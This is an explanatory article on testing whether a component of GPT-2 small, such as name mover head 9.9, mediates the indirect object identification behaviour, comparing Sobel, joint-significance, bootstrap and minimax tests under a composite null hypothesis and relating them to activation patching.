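# Testing whether a neural-network component mediates a behaviour: mediation tests under a composite null

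## What it means for a component to carry an effect

Mediation analysis is the branch of statistics used to determine whether one variable, the exposure (X), affects another, the outcome (Y), through a third, the mediator (M). Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore affect recovery both through aspirin and in other ways, and the analyst wants to know whether any of the effect runs through aspirin, or how much.

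Researchers who study the internals of language models also ask whether a component carries an effect. The exposure is a change to the input text, the outcome is a score computed from the model's output, and the mediator is a component such as a neuron or an attention head. An explanation of the behaviour should include any component that carries the effect.

The statistical methods were developed in the social sciences. In 1982 Michael Sobel derived an approximate standard error for an indirect effect, which let researchers test one. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, then gave psychologists three conditions to check: the exposure must significantly predict the mediator, the mediator must significantly predict the outcome, and the exposure's link to the outcome should lose its significance once the equation includes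 the mediator. Both methods relied on linear equations. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland (1992), defined direct and indirect effects through counterfactuals, so the definitions also cover non-linear systems.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models. They changed the prompt "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They then measured how much of such shifts passed through individual neurons and attention heads. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) credit that work with popularising causal methods in interpretability.

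### The running example: Mary, John and a drink

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary" after the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how it does this and named the task indirect object identification. One can do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

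The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every word, an attention head gathers information from that word and the ones before it, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers take their input from this total. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final word into one raw score, or logit, for each possible next word. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The outcome Y here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which amounts to odds of about 35 to 1.

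They traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the same thing in two steps. A previous token head stores a record of "John" at the word after its first occurrence, and an induction head at the second "John" retrieves that record. S-inhibition heads pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John", and the name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, and backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular ones are disabled. In the running example, the mediator M is the output of name mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) at the last word.

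The exposure needs a second prompt for comparison. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". We call the resulting sentence the baseline prompt (X = 0) and the original the changed prompt (X = 1). The two differ in only one word. Baseline sentences follow the same distribution as the originals with the two roles exchanged, so the mean of Y on them should be near −3.56, and the total effect of X on Y should be near 7.1.

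Other baselines define other exposures. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several baselines for a close variant of this sentence, in which John gives Mary a bottle of milk. Swapping one name for the other changes which person is the indirect object, but both prompts still repeat a name. A baseline with three unrelated names removes the repetition, so the comparison also reveals components that detect it. A component of the same network can therefore mediate one contrast and not the other.

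### The linear model

A head's output is a list of numbers. For the moment let M be a single one, say how strongly the output of head 9.9 favours "Mary" over "John". The classical model of mediation then consists of two equations:

M = m0 + aX + u

Y = c0 + cX + bM + v

Here m0 and c0 are constants and u and v are errors with mean zero. The coefficient a is the effect of the exposure on the mediator. The coefficient b is the effect of the mediator on the outcome with the exposure held fixed, and c is whatever the exposure does to the outcome by other routes. Putting the first equation into the second gives

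Y = (c0 + b·m0) + (c + ab)X + (bu + v)

Moving X from 0 to 1 therefore changes Y by c + ab on average, where c is the direct effect and ab is the indirect effect, the part that M carries. As a hypothetical example, if the changed prompt raises M by 4 and each unit of M adds 0.5 to the logit difference, the head carries 2 of the roughly 7 points.

The algebra depends on the assumption that u and v are independent. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (He, Song and Xu, 2023) uses the same two equations, with extra terms for known confounders, and derives this independence from the absence of unmeasured confounders. In a network, the experimenter chooses X, so nothing confounds X. But other heads respond to the same sentence, and some of them influence both head 9.9 and the output. A regression on recorded activations can attribute their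 effect on the output to head 9.9 and so misestimate b. Setting M directly avoids this error and removes the need for linear equations.

### Natural effects and the patching runs that compute them

Write M(x) for the activation that the head takes of its own accord when the input is x, and Y(x, m) for the score when the input is x and the experimenter sets the head to m. Two indirect effects follow, where E is the average over prompts:

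NIE = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) ]

PIE = E[ Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) both measure the effect of changing the head from its baseline value to its value on the changed prompt. The rest of the network processes the changed prompt throughout for the NIE and the baseline prompt throughout for the PIE.

In the linear model, both expressions equal ab, because each reduces to b(M(1) − M(0)) and M(1) − M(0) = a.

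Neither quantity is easy to obtain in a medical study. Y(0, M(1)) is the recovery of a patient who goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led that patient to take. We can observe that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Vig and colleagues point out that language models avoid this problem, because we can run the same sentence through a model again under any intervention. Activation patching does this by replacing a component's activation during one run with its value from a run on another input. Four runs are enough to compute every term in the two definitions.

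| Prompt | Source of the head's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| changed | the changed prompt (no patch) | Y(1, M(1)) |
| changed | the baseline prompt | Y(1, M(0)) |
| baseline | the changed prompt | Y(0, M(1)) |
| baseline | the baseline prompt (no patch) | Y(0, M(0)) |

Interpretability researchers usually call the X = 1 prompt "clean" and the X = 0 prompt "corrupted", which is where the two procedures get their names. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and saves the head's activation, runs the clean prompt and records the score, then runs the clean prompt again with the saved activation in place of the head's own. The drop in the score is that prompt's contribution to the NIE. In the running example, the experimenter replaces head 9.9's output with the output it would have had if Mary had been the giver, while every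 other head in its layer and below still computes its output from "John gave".

Denoising patches in the opposite direction and computes the PIE. The experimenter saves the head's activation on the changed prompt, inserts it into a run on the baseline prompt, and records how far the score rises above that of an unpatched baseline run. Zhang and Nanda's procedure is a form of denoising. When they use the logit difference, they also divide the rise by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means complete restoration and 0 means none.

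Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of head 9.9 on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three random names as the baseline, and found a PIE of 2.575 and an NIE of 0.294. The difference is the interaction (INT), the extent to which the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

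Papers use these labels differently. Pearl holds X at its reference value, so the "natural indirect effect" in his paper, and later in Vig and colleagues' paper, is the PIE as defined here. In contrast, He and colleagues hold X at its new value and use the same name for the NIE. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the PIE the pure natural indirect effect and the NIE the total natural indirect effect.

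### Three ways for the effect to be absent

In the linear model, "no mediation" means ab = 0. A product is zero when either factor is zero, so the hypothesis covers three cases: a = 0 with b non-zero, b = 0 with a non-zero, and both zero. Statisticians call a hypothesis with several such cases a composite null. On a graph with a on one axis and b on the other, it consists of the two axes, and the double null, where both links are missing, is the point where they cross.

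The wiring of GPT-2 supplies a clean instance of each. Information in the model flows only from earlier words to later ones. Take a previous token head's output at "went", the word after the first "John". It cannot respond to a swap of the second name, which comes later in the sentence, so a is exactly zero. Induction heads nevertheless use that output to locate the repeated name, and overwriting it with something unrelated would disturb them. This is a component that ignores the changed word and yet matters to the result. (With three unrelated names as the baseline, the same output does change, and the head becomes a candidate mediator again.)

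The reverse case occurs in the output of a last-layer head at the second name. This output differs between "John" and "Mary", but no later attention layer can move that information to the end of the sentence. The output therefore cannot affect the prediction after "to", and b is exactly zero. The same head's output at the first "Mary" has neither link. It comes before the swapped name, so it cannot respond to the swap, and no later attention layer can move its information to the last word.

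Probing and ablation, two popular kinds of evidence, each cover only one link. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the input from a component's activation. A successful probe shows that the activation varies with the input, which is link a. Vig and colleagues object that the information may be there by coincidence, without the model using it. Ablation deletes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. The result is evidence about link b but does not test link a. Wang and colleagues warn that later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, in which case deleting the head does damage even if its output is the same on every prompt.

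The architecture forces links to be exactly zero at certain positions. At other positions, training determines how strongly a head responds and how much later layers use its output. Those links will more often be tiny than exactly zero, and researchers have to estimate them.

### What is random, and what a test does with it

A trained network such as GPT-2 is deterministic here, so the same sentence produces the same activations and logits on every run. Noising therefore gives the exact effect for one pair of prompts, and no statistical test is needed. Uncertainty arises when researchers use a sample of pairs to make claims about a whole distribution of prompts. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and their claims concern all such sentences. Each sampled pair of prompts is like a patient in a trial. Pair i yields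 a difference d_i = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). The mean of the d_i estimates the NIE, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the d_i divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The error terms u and v in the linear model likewise represent variation from one prompt to the next.

Zhang and Nanda average over 500 prompts in their experiments on this task, and Vig and colleagues' main dataset has 2,873 sentences, from 17 templates and 169 professions. Prompts are easy to generate, so a researcher can usually produce enough of them to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. The estimated size of the effect therefore deserves as much attention as the test result. A larger sample does not extend the result to other kinds of text, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompt distribution used. Averaging can also hide opposing effects.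 For example, a head that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has an NIE of zero.

A hypothesis test uses such a sample to decide whether to declare that the component carries an effect. The null hypothesis is that it carries none. The analyst computes a p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null and declares mediation. This threshold, written alpha, is the level of the test and is meant to cap the rate of false rejections. The size is the actual rate of false rejections. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, that is, of detecting a component that carries an effect.

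Under a composite null, a test's false rejection rate can differ across the three cases. The analyst does not know which case holds, so the rate must stay at or below alpha in all of them. He and colleagues report that the two standard tests reject far less often than alpha allows under the double null, and this conservativeness also reduces their power to detect weak effects.

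## Theory: the two standard tests and why they reject too rarely

Both standard tests of mediation use the same two t statistics. Suppose a researcher records a head's activation and the logit difference on a few hundred prompts, some baseline and some changed, and fits the two equations of the linear model by regression. This gives estimates â and b̂ of the two links, with standard errors s_a and s_b. The t statistics are T_a = â/s_a and T_b = b̂/s_b. In a large sample, each is approximately normal, with standard deviation 1 and mean equal to the true link divided by its standard error. If a link is absent, its statistic has mean zero and exceeds 1.96 in absolute value only about 5% of the time.

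The two statistics are also close to independent. Under the linear model, b̂ has mean b whatever values M takes in the sample, so an unusually high â gives no reason to expect a high or low b̂. *Improved Tests for Mediation* (Hillier, van Garderen and van Giersbergen, 2024) proves the independence for large samples without assuming that the errors are normal or have constant variance. The proof does require both equations to be correct. If the regression omits a confounder, T_b has the wrong mean, and neither test can correct for that.

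### The Sobel test

The natural estimate of the indirect effect ab is the product âb̂. To test it, the analyst needs a standard error for a product, and Sobel obtained one from the delta method, which replaces a curved function of the estimates with its tangent. The error in the product splits exactly into three terms:

âb̂ − ab = b(â − a) + a(b̂ − b) + (â − a)(b̂ − b)

The first two terms each contain one estimation error, multiplied by a fixed number. The third is a product of two errors, which is normally much smaller, and the delta method drops it. Because the two errors are independent, the remaining terms have variance b²s_a² + a²s_b². The analyst does not know a and b, so the estimates take their place, and the test statistic is

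S = âb̂ / sqrt(b̂²s_a² + â²s_b²)

Dividing top and bottom by s_a·s_b leaves only the two t statistics:

S = T_a·T_b / sqrt(T_a² + T_b²)

The Sobel test treats S as a standard normal variable and rejects at level 0.05 when S is beyond 1.96 in either direction.

Squaring the formula and turning it upside down gives a form that is easier to reason with:

1/S² = 1/T_a² + 1/T_b²

Both terms on the right are positive, so 1/S² is larger than either of them. Ignoring signs, S is therefore smaller than the smaller of the two t statistics. The gap is widest when the two are equal. S is then smaller by a factor of √2, so both t statistics have to reach 2.77 before the Sobel test rejects. When one statistic is far larger than the other, S almost equals the smaller one.

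### The joint-significance test

The joint-significance test considers each link separately instead of their product, and rejects the null of no mediation only if both links are significant. Its p-value is the larger of the two links' p-values, so it is also called MaxP. At level 0.05, it rejects when both t statistics exceed 1.96 in absolute value. S is smaller in absolute value than either t statistic, so joint significance rejects whenever Sobel does, at any level.

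The difference can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a hypothetical head has â = 0.44 and b̂ = 0.46, each with a standard error of 0.20. Then T_a = 2.2 and T_b = 2.3, with p-values of about 0.028 and 0.021, so the joint-significance test rejects with p = 0.028. The Sobel statistic is 5.06/3.18 = 1.59, with a p-value of about 0.11. A researcher using the Sobel test would report no evidence of mediation, although both links are significant.

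Joint significance is the likelihood-ratio test for this problem, as van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2020) note in *A Nearly Similar Powerful Test for Mediation*. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much worse the model fits the data when the null is imposed. If the observed pair (T_a, T_b) is a point on a plane, the null consists of the two axes, and the loss of fit is the squared distance from the point to the nearer axis. That distance is the smaller of |T_a| and |T_b|.

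Tofighi and Kelley (2020), in *Improved Inference in Mediation Analysis*, use a likelihood-ratio test. They fit the mediation model twice, once freely and once under the constraint ab = 0, and compare the difference in fit with a chi-square distribution. For the constrained fit, the software has to search over every way of meeting the constraint. With one mediator and a large sample, this procedure amounts to the joint-significance test. It also extends to models with several mediators, but the chi-square distribution is wrong for it at the double null, as explained below.

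### Why joint significance keeps its level

The joint test needs no correction for multiple testing, even though it tests both a and b at level alpha = 0.05, because it rejects only if both tests reject. If a = 0, the test of a rejects with probability at most alpha, so the probability that both tests reject is also at most alpha. The same reasoning applies to the test of b if b = 0. Under the composite null, at least one of a and b is zero, so the false rejection rate never exceeds alpha.

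Leibovici and Goldberg (2021), in *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses*, classify the joint significance test as an intersection-union test. In such a test, the null is a union of simpler hypotheses, and the rejection region is the intersection of the regions for testing each one. The guarantee on its false-positive rate holds however the two link tests depend on each other. This matters for networks because a researcher may estimate both links from the same prompts, and the prompts that change a head's activity most may also be the ones on which the output responds most. The guarantee also covers the Sobel test, which rejects only when the joint significance test does.

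The argument requires each link test to reject a true null no more often than its nominal level. If confounding makes the test of b reject 30% of the time when b = 0, the joint test can falsely reject up to 30% of the time.

The guarantee is only an upper bound on the false-rejection rate. Under the double null with independent statistics, each link test rejects with probability alpha, and both reject with probability alpha². At level 0.05 that is 0.0025, or one false rejection in 400 tests, where the level would allow 20. The alpha² rate depends on independence. If each statistic were significant exactly when the other was, the joint test would reject at the double null with probability 0.05, and if the two were never significant on the same sample, it would never reject.

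### Why the Sobel statistic is too small at the double null

The delta method keeps only the first two terms of the error in âb̂, whose factors b and a are the derivatives of ab with respect to a and b. At the double null both factors are zero, so these terms vanish and the error consists entirely of the term the method drops. That term is a product of two errors that each shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, so the error in âb̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as it does when one link is present.

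Sobel's standard error stays above zero even when the derivatives are zero, because the formula uses the estimates â and b̂, which are never exactly zero. In units of s_a·s_b, the product âb̂ is T_a·T_b, whose true variance at the double null is 1. The formula estimates that variance as T_a² + T_b², which averages 2, so the test usually divides by too large a standard error. The standard error is also largest when the product is large, since both grow with the same two statistics, and this pushes S even closer to zero.

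The exact result is that S has a normal distribution with variance 1/4, so its standard deviation is half of what the test assumes. Glonek proved this in 1993. Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh (2013), in *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular*, give a short proof. Two independent standard normal variables define a random point on the plane, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Write it in polar coordinates, with distance r and angle φ:

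T_a = r cos φ, T_b = r sin φ

Since T_a² + T_b² = r², the statistic becomes

S = r² cos φ sin φ / r = r cos φ sin φ = ½ r sin 2φ

The angle φ is uniform around the circle and independent of r. The doubled angle 2φ is also uniform, because it goes round the circle twice as φ goes round once. So r sin 2φ has the same distribution as r sin φ, which is T_b, a standard normal variable. S is therefore distributed as half a standard normal variable.

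Drton and Xiao (2016) give another proof in *Wald tests of singular hypotheses*, starting from 1/S² = 1/T_a² + 1/T_b². If Z is standard normal, 1/Z² has the same distribution as the time a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) takes to first reach height 1. The walk starts afresh from there, so the sum of two independent such times has the same distribution as the time to reach height 2. That time is distributed as four times the time to reach height 1, so 1/S² is distributed as 4/Z², and S² as Z²/4.

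The second proof extends to longer chains. Many paths in a network have more than one intermediate step, as when an S-inhibition head passes a signal to a name mover head. If all three links in a path are absent and their estimates are independent, the Sobel statistic has a standard deviation of 1/3, so its absolute value exceeds 1.96 about four times in a billion. All three links are jointly significant with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

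Drton and Xiao also stress that, surprisingly, Glonek's theorem gives a variance of 1/4 for two links even if the two estimates are correlated, provided that the standard error accounts for the correlation. The alpha² result for joint significance does not hold if the estimates are correlated.

With two links, the Sobel statistic S is distributed under the double null as half of a standard normal variable. The test therefore rejects only when that variable exceeds 3.92 in absolute value, twice the usual cutoff of 1.96, which has probability 0.00009. In the example with T_a = 2.2 and T_b = 2.3, S was 1.59 and the Sobel p-value was 0.11. Under the double null, a value at least that large would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

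### Between the double null and a single missing link

In van Garderen and van Giersbergen's account of the large-sample theory, S has variance 1/4 when both links are exactly zero, and variance 1 when one is zero and the other has any fixed non-zero value. In finite samples, the distribution does not jump this way. Instead, the false rejection rate rises smoothly with the non-zero link's distance from zero, measured in standard errors.

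For joint significance the rate is easy to compute. Suppose one link is absent. Its test rejects with probability alpha, and the other link's test rejects with a probability that depends on the link's strength. Hillier and colleagues give the size as the product of the two. At level 0.05:

| Distance of the non-zero link from zero, in standard errors | Chance that this link is significant | Size of the joint-significance test |
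|---|---|---|
| 0 (double null) | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.043 |

The size of the joint significance test comes close to 0.05 only when the non-zero link is strong enough for its own test to detect it almost every time. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen show that the Sobel test's size is lower throughout and stays near zero over a wider range.

Lowering the threshold until the size at the double null is 0.05 makes both tests reject too often when one link is strong and the other is absent. For joint significance, the new threshold would be 1.217 instead of 1.96, which amounts to testing each link at level √0.05, or about 0.22. For the Sobel test it would be 0.98. The strong link is always significant, so the false rejection rate is that of the absent link's test, about 22% for joint significance and 33% for Sobel. Leibovici and Goldberg observe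 that we could use the looser threshold if we knew that the double null was the only possible null case.

The ordinary thresholds are therefore set to guard against a case that may be far from the truth. Roy and Zhang (2026), in *Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis*, attribute the low power of both tests to the fact that each takes its null distribution from only part of the null. We cannot determine from the sample which part applies, because a link one standard error from zero is hard to distinguish from no link.

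### Weak mediators go undetected

The probability of rejection changes smoothly with a and b, so a test that almost never rejects at the double null will also almost never reject close to it. This means the test will miss most real mediators whose two links are both weak, because their values of a and b lie close to the double null.

The power of the joint significance test is the product of the powers of the tests on the two links. If both links lie one standard error from zero, each is significant 17% of the time and both are significant 2.9% of the time. The test therefore detects this real effect less often than the 5% rate at which it may reject when there is no effect. Power rises to 27% when both links are two standard errors from zero, and to 72% when both are three. *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis* (Miles and Chambaz, 2021) gives the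 worst-case power as alpha², which means that a test at the 5% level misses real mediation 99.75% of the time when both links are close enough to zero.

More data helps, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Suppose that with 100 prompts both links lie one standard error from zero. To detect the mediator 80% of the time, the researcher needs both links at about 3.2 standard errors, which takes roughly 1,000 prompts. Increasing the sample tenfold is easy when a program can generate the prompts, but hard in a clinical trial. Even with 1,000 prompts, the same problem remains for weaker components whose links lie only one standard error from zero at that sample size.

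Failing to reject is therefore poor evidence that a component has no mediated effect. The usual confidence interval, âb̂ plus or minus 1.96 of Sobel's standard errors, can understate the uncertainty about the effect's size. Bei and Navjeevan (2026), in *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy*, find in simulations that near the double null this interval contains the true effect less often than it should.

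The same formula can give a conservative test and an overconfident interval because the test concerns only the value zero. Suppose the true value of each link is one standard error above zero, so that the true effect is 1 in units of s_a·s_b. In an unlucky sample, the t statistics might be 0.2 and 0.3. The estimated effect is then 0.06 with a Sobel standard error of 0.36, and the interval runs from −0.65 to 0.77. The interval contains zero, so the test does not reject, but it excludes the true value of 1. It is too short because the standard error is small when both estimates are small.

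Bei and Navjeevan prove that no other estimator of ab would remove the difficulty. They study links that stay a fixed number of standard errors from zero as the sample grows, and show that the error of any suitably scaled estimator depends on the exact distances. These distances cannot be estimated precisely, because each t statistic typically differs from the corresponding distance by about 1, however large the sample. Bei and Navjeevan construct intervals that are still valid, but any valid interval must allow for this uncertainty, and so must any test that recovers some of the lost power.

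### The ordinary bootstrap does not help

Many researchers bootstrap instead of using Sobel's formula. They draw n prompts from their sample with replacement, refit both equations, record the product of the two estimates, and repeat this thousands of times. They use the middle 95% of the products as a confidence interval and declare mediation if it excludes zero. The procedure needs neither a standard error nor a normal distribution, but that doesn't necessarily protect it from the failure of the delta method.

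The trouble is that resampling imitates a population whose links are â and b̂. At the double null the true links are zero, but the estimates are not, and they typically lie about one standard error away. Write â* and b̂* for the estimates from one resample. The error in the resampled product is

â*b̂* − âb̂ = b̂(â* − â) + â(b̂* − b̂) + (â* − â)(b̂* − b̂)

In the original sample, the first two terms were zero because they contained the factors b = 0 and a = 0. The resample replaces these factors with the estimates b̂ and â. He et al. show that the two terms do not become negligible in large samples because, as n grows, the estimates and the resampling errors shrink towards zero at the same rate. In units of s_a·s_b, the resampled product has variance T_a² + T_b² + 1, which averages 3, whereas the true variance is 1.

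Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, show that this failure is general. They prove that where a function's first derivative is zero, the ordinary bootstrap reproduces the limiting distribution of the estimate only if the second derivative is also zero, in which case the limit is useless for inference. Their simplest example is the square of a mean when the mean is zero. Babu's correction from the 1980s subtracts the first-order terms from each resampled error. For mediation this would leave (â* − â)(b̂* − b̂), which has the right distribution at the double null. Away from the double null, however, the subtracted terms matter most, so an analyst would have to know which case held before deciding whether to subtract them.

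A rough calculation shows how the failure affects the percentile interval described above. In a large sample, the resampled link estimates scatter around â and b̂ almost independently, with the usual standard errors. The interval excludes zero when fewer than 2.5% of the resampled products have the opposite sign to âb̂. A product changes sign when exactly one of its two factors does. With T_a = 2.2 and T_b = 2.3, the factors change sign in 1.4% and 1.1% of resamples, and exactly one of them does so in about 2.4%. The bootstrap therefore barely rejects at the 5% level. Its p-value is about 0.049, compared with 0.028 for the joint significance test and 0.11 for the Sobel test.

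In this approximation, the chance that exactly one factor changes sign is never lower than the chance that either given factor does. So the percentile bootstrap rejects only when both links are individually significant, and its size at the double null is below 0.0025. This agrees with simulations cited by He and colleagues, in which the bootstrap rejects too rarely at the double null. But van Garderen and van Giersbergen say that bootstrap procedures for this problem reject a true null too often, and Tofighi and Kelley report that popular interval-based tests produce too few false positives in some settings and too many in others. Whether the bootstrap rejects too rarely or too often must depend on the version, since some versions shift the interval or use the resamples to set a critical value.

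### Why the total effect need not be significant

Baron and Kenny's procedure starts by testing the total effect of X on Y, a step that neither test includes. The procedure requires the exposure's link to the outcome to lose its significance, which presupposes that the link was significant to begin with. If the total effect is not significant, the analyst stops, on the rationale that without an effect there is nothing to mediate.

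In the linear model, the total effect is c + ab, and the hypothesis of no mediation concerns only ab. If the direct effect c has the opposite sign to ab, the two can cancel, so the total effect can be zero even when the mediated effect is large. GPT-2's name mover heads and negative name mover heads also have opposing effects. The name movers' effect is much larger in the running example, but on a task where the two groups balanced, the total effect would be zero, and Baron and Kenny's first step would end the search before any head was examined.

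Requiring a significant total effect can also discard a mediator when nothing opposes it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called “Full” or “Complete” Mediation* for samples in which the indirect effect is significant and the direct effect is not. In a hypothetical study of 100 prompts, half have X = 0 and half have X = 1, with a = 0.8, b = 0.4, no direct effect, and errors u and v of standard deviation 1. The standard errors of the two links are about 0.2 and 0.1, so both links lie about four standard errors from zero, and the joint-significance test detects the mediator about 96% of the time. The total effect is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with a standard error of about 0.22, so it is significant in only about 32% of samples. The total-effect test has less power because it must detect the small product of two moderately strong links amid all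 the variation in Y.

Methodologists gradually gave up the requirement that the total effect be significant. Han and colleagues describe proposals from 1998 onwards to suspend it where the direct and indirect effects might have opposite signs, and later calls by Hayes in 2009 and Zhao and colleagues in 2010 to drop it altogether. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues proved that, under least-squares estimation with the usual tests, the total effect must be significant if the direct and indirect effects are both significant and have the same sign. The requirement is therefore redundant in that case, and in other cases it risks rejecting a real mediator.

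Interpretability researchers still have a practical reason to choose prompts with a large total effect, because the total effect is the denominator of Zhang and Nanda's normalised score. When it is close to zero, the score becomes unstable, and the unnormalised change in the logit difference is the better measure to report.

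## Theory: tests that recover power, and what they give up

At the double null, the joint-significance test leaves most of its 5% error allowance unused, but lowering its threshold would cause too many false rejections when one link is strong. Some statisticians use more of the allowance by adding regions of the (T_a, T_b) plane to the test's rejection region. Others use the data to judge which null case holds and set the threshold to match.

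### The minimax test

In the test that Miles and Chambaz propose, the analyst computes the usual two-sided p-value for each link, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into twenty equal parts, and rejects the null if both p-values fall in the same part.

When both p-values fall in the lowest part, from 0 to 0.05, both links are significant, so the test rejects whenever the joint significance test does. Rejecting in the other nineteen parts as well raises the size to 0.05. If b = 0, T_b is standard normal and independent of T_a, so its p-value is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty parts. Wherever the p-value for a falls, the p-value for b has exactly a 1 in 20 chance of falling in the same part. The size is therefore 0.05 whether a is zero, weak or strong. The same argument applies with the links exchanged when a = 0.

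A test is exactly calibrated, or "similar" in statistical terminology, if its size equals its level at every point of the null. The test is also minimax, meaning that no other test at its level has higher worst-case power. Because power changes smoothly with the links, no test at level 0.05 can have worst-case power above 5%. The minimax test reaches 5%, while joint significance reaches only 0.25%.

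For a single component, the gain in power is modest. If both links lie one standard error from zero, the minimax test detects the mediator 7.0% of the time, against 2.9% for joint significance. At two standard errors, the detection rates are about 29% and 27%.

The construction works only if 1/alpha is a whole number. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen prove that, within a broad class of tests, no exactly calibrated test exists at other levels. Miles and Chambaz give a slightly conservative version for those levels. When the nominal level is below 0.05, the size of this version is at most 0.0006 below it.

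They also extend the idea to paths with three links, using a Latin square, a 20-by-20 grid in which each of twenty symbols occurs once in every row and once in every column. The p-values of two links determine a row and a column, and the symbol there determines which part the third p-value must fall in for the test to reject. Whichever link is absent, the p-values of the other two leave exactly one part where its p-value leads to rejection, so the size is again 0.05.

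The two-link test can, strangely, declare mediation when both estimates are almost exactly zero but not when both are moderately large. For t statistics of 0.01 and 0.02, the p-values are 0.992 and 0.984. Both lie in the top part, so the test rejects the null hypothesis of no mediation. For t statistics of 1.5 and 1.9, the p-values are 0.134 and 0.057, which lie in different parts, so the test does not reject it.

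### Keeping the rejection region away from zero

Miles and Chambaz prove that any exactly calibrated test must behave like this to some extent. Its rejection region must come arbitrarily close to the null, which consists of the two axes of the plane.

The proof again starts from b = 0. Let r(t) be the probability that the test rejects when T_a = t. The size is the average of r(T_a), where T_a is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean that depends on the strength of a. Exact calibration requires this average to be 0.05 for every possible mean. Because the normal distribution has a property called completeness, only a constant function can have the same average under every mean. So r(t) must be 0.05 at essentially every t. A test that never rejects when T_a is between −0.1 and 0.1 has r(t) = 0 there, so it cannot be exactly calibrated.

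Miles and Chambaz truncate the minimax test so that it never rejects when either statistic is within a chosen distance of zero. With a distance of 0.1, the size at the double null drops only to about 0.045. At 1.96, the test becomes the joint-significance test.

Van Garderen and van Giersbergen instead take the absolute values of the two t statistics and compare the smaller with a critical value that depends on the larger. If the larger statistic is 2.1 or more, the critical value is the usual 1.96. It drops to 1.87 when the larger statistic is 2.0, and to 0.96 when it is 1.0. They chose the critical values numerically, to keep the size nearly constant and the power close to the best attainable. The test never rejects when either statistic is below 0.1, yet its size stays within 0.00001 of 0.05. They report that its largest gain in power over standard tests is close to five percentage points.

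Hillier and colleagues offer a rule that needs only one extra number. It rejects if the joint significance test does, or if the two t statistics are nearly equal in size, with the smaller squared statistic more than 0.8744 times the larger. Its size is about 0.044 at the double null and rises to just over 0.05 for some strengths of the non-zero link. The rule has a critical ratio for every percentage level, chosen so that rejection at one level implies rejection at all higher levels, which allows it to yield a p-value. It still rejects when both statistics are arbitrarily close to zero, if they are similar enough in size.

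Miles and Chambaz also used a computer to search for the best rejection region. They divided the square where both statistics lie between −3.92 and 3.92 into 16,384 cells, and used the joint-significance test outside it. An optimisation program then chose the probability of rejection in each cell to minimise the average loss from wrong decisions, while holding the size at or below 0.05 at 513 points along the axes. The result is called a Bayes-risk test because the loss is averaged over a prior distribution for the links, here a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of about two standard errors.

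The shape of the rejection region depends on the loss function. If all wrong decisions carry the same loss, the program adds four separate islands to the joint-significance region, none of them within 0.1 of an axis. If missing a large effect carries a greater loss than missing a small one, the program adds a patch around the origin, which a further version of the test excludes. The program has to be run again for each new significance level, and the Bayes-risk tests have no p-value.

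### Guessing which null case holds

He and colleagues repair the ordinary bootstrap by removing its two surplus error terms when the data look like the double null. For each resample, they check whether T_a and T_b are both below a threshold in the original sample and in the resample. If so, they record (â* − â)(b̂* − b̂) as the resampled error; otherwise, they record the ordinary error, â*b̂* − âb̂. The test rejects when âb̂ falls outside the middle 95% of the recorded errors.

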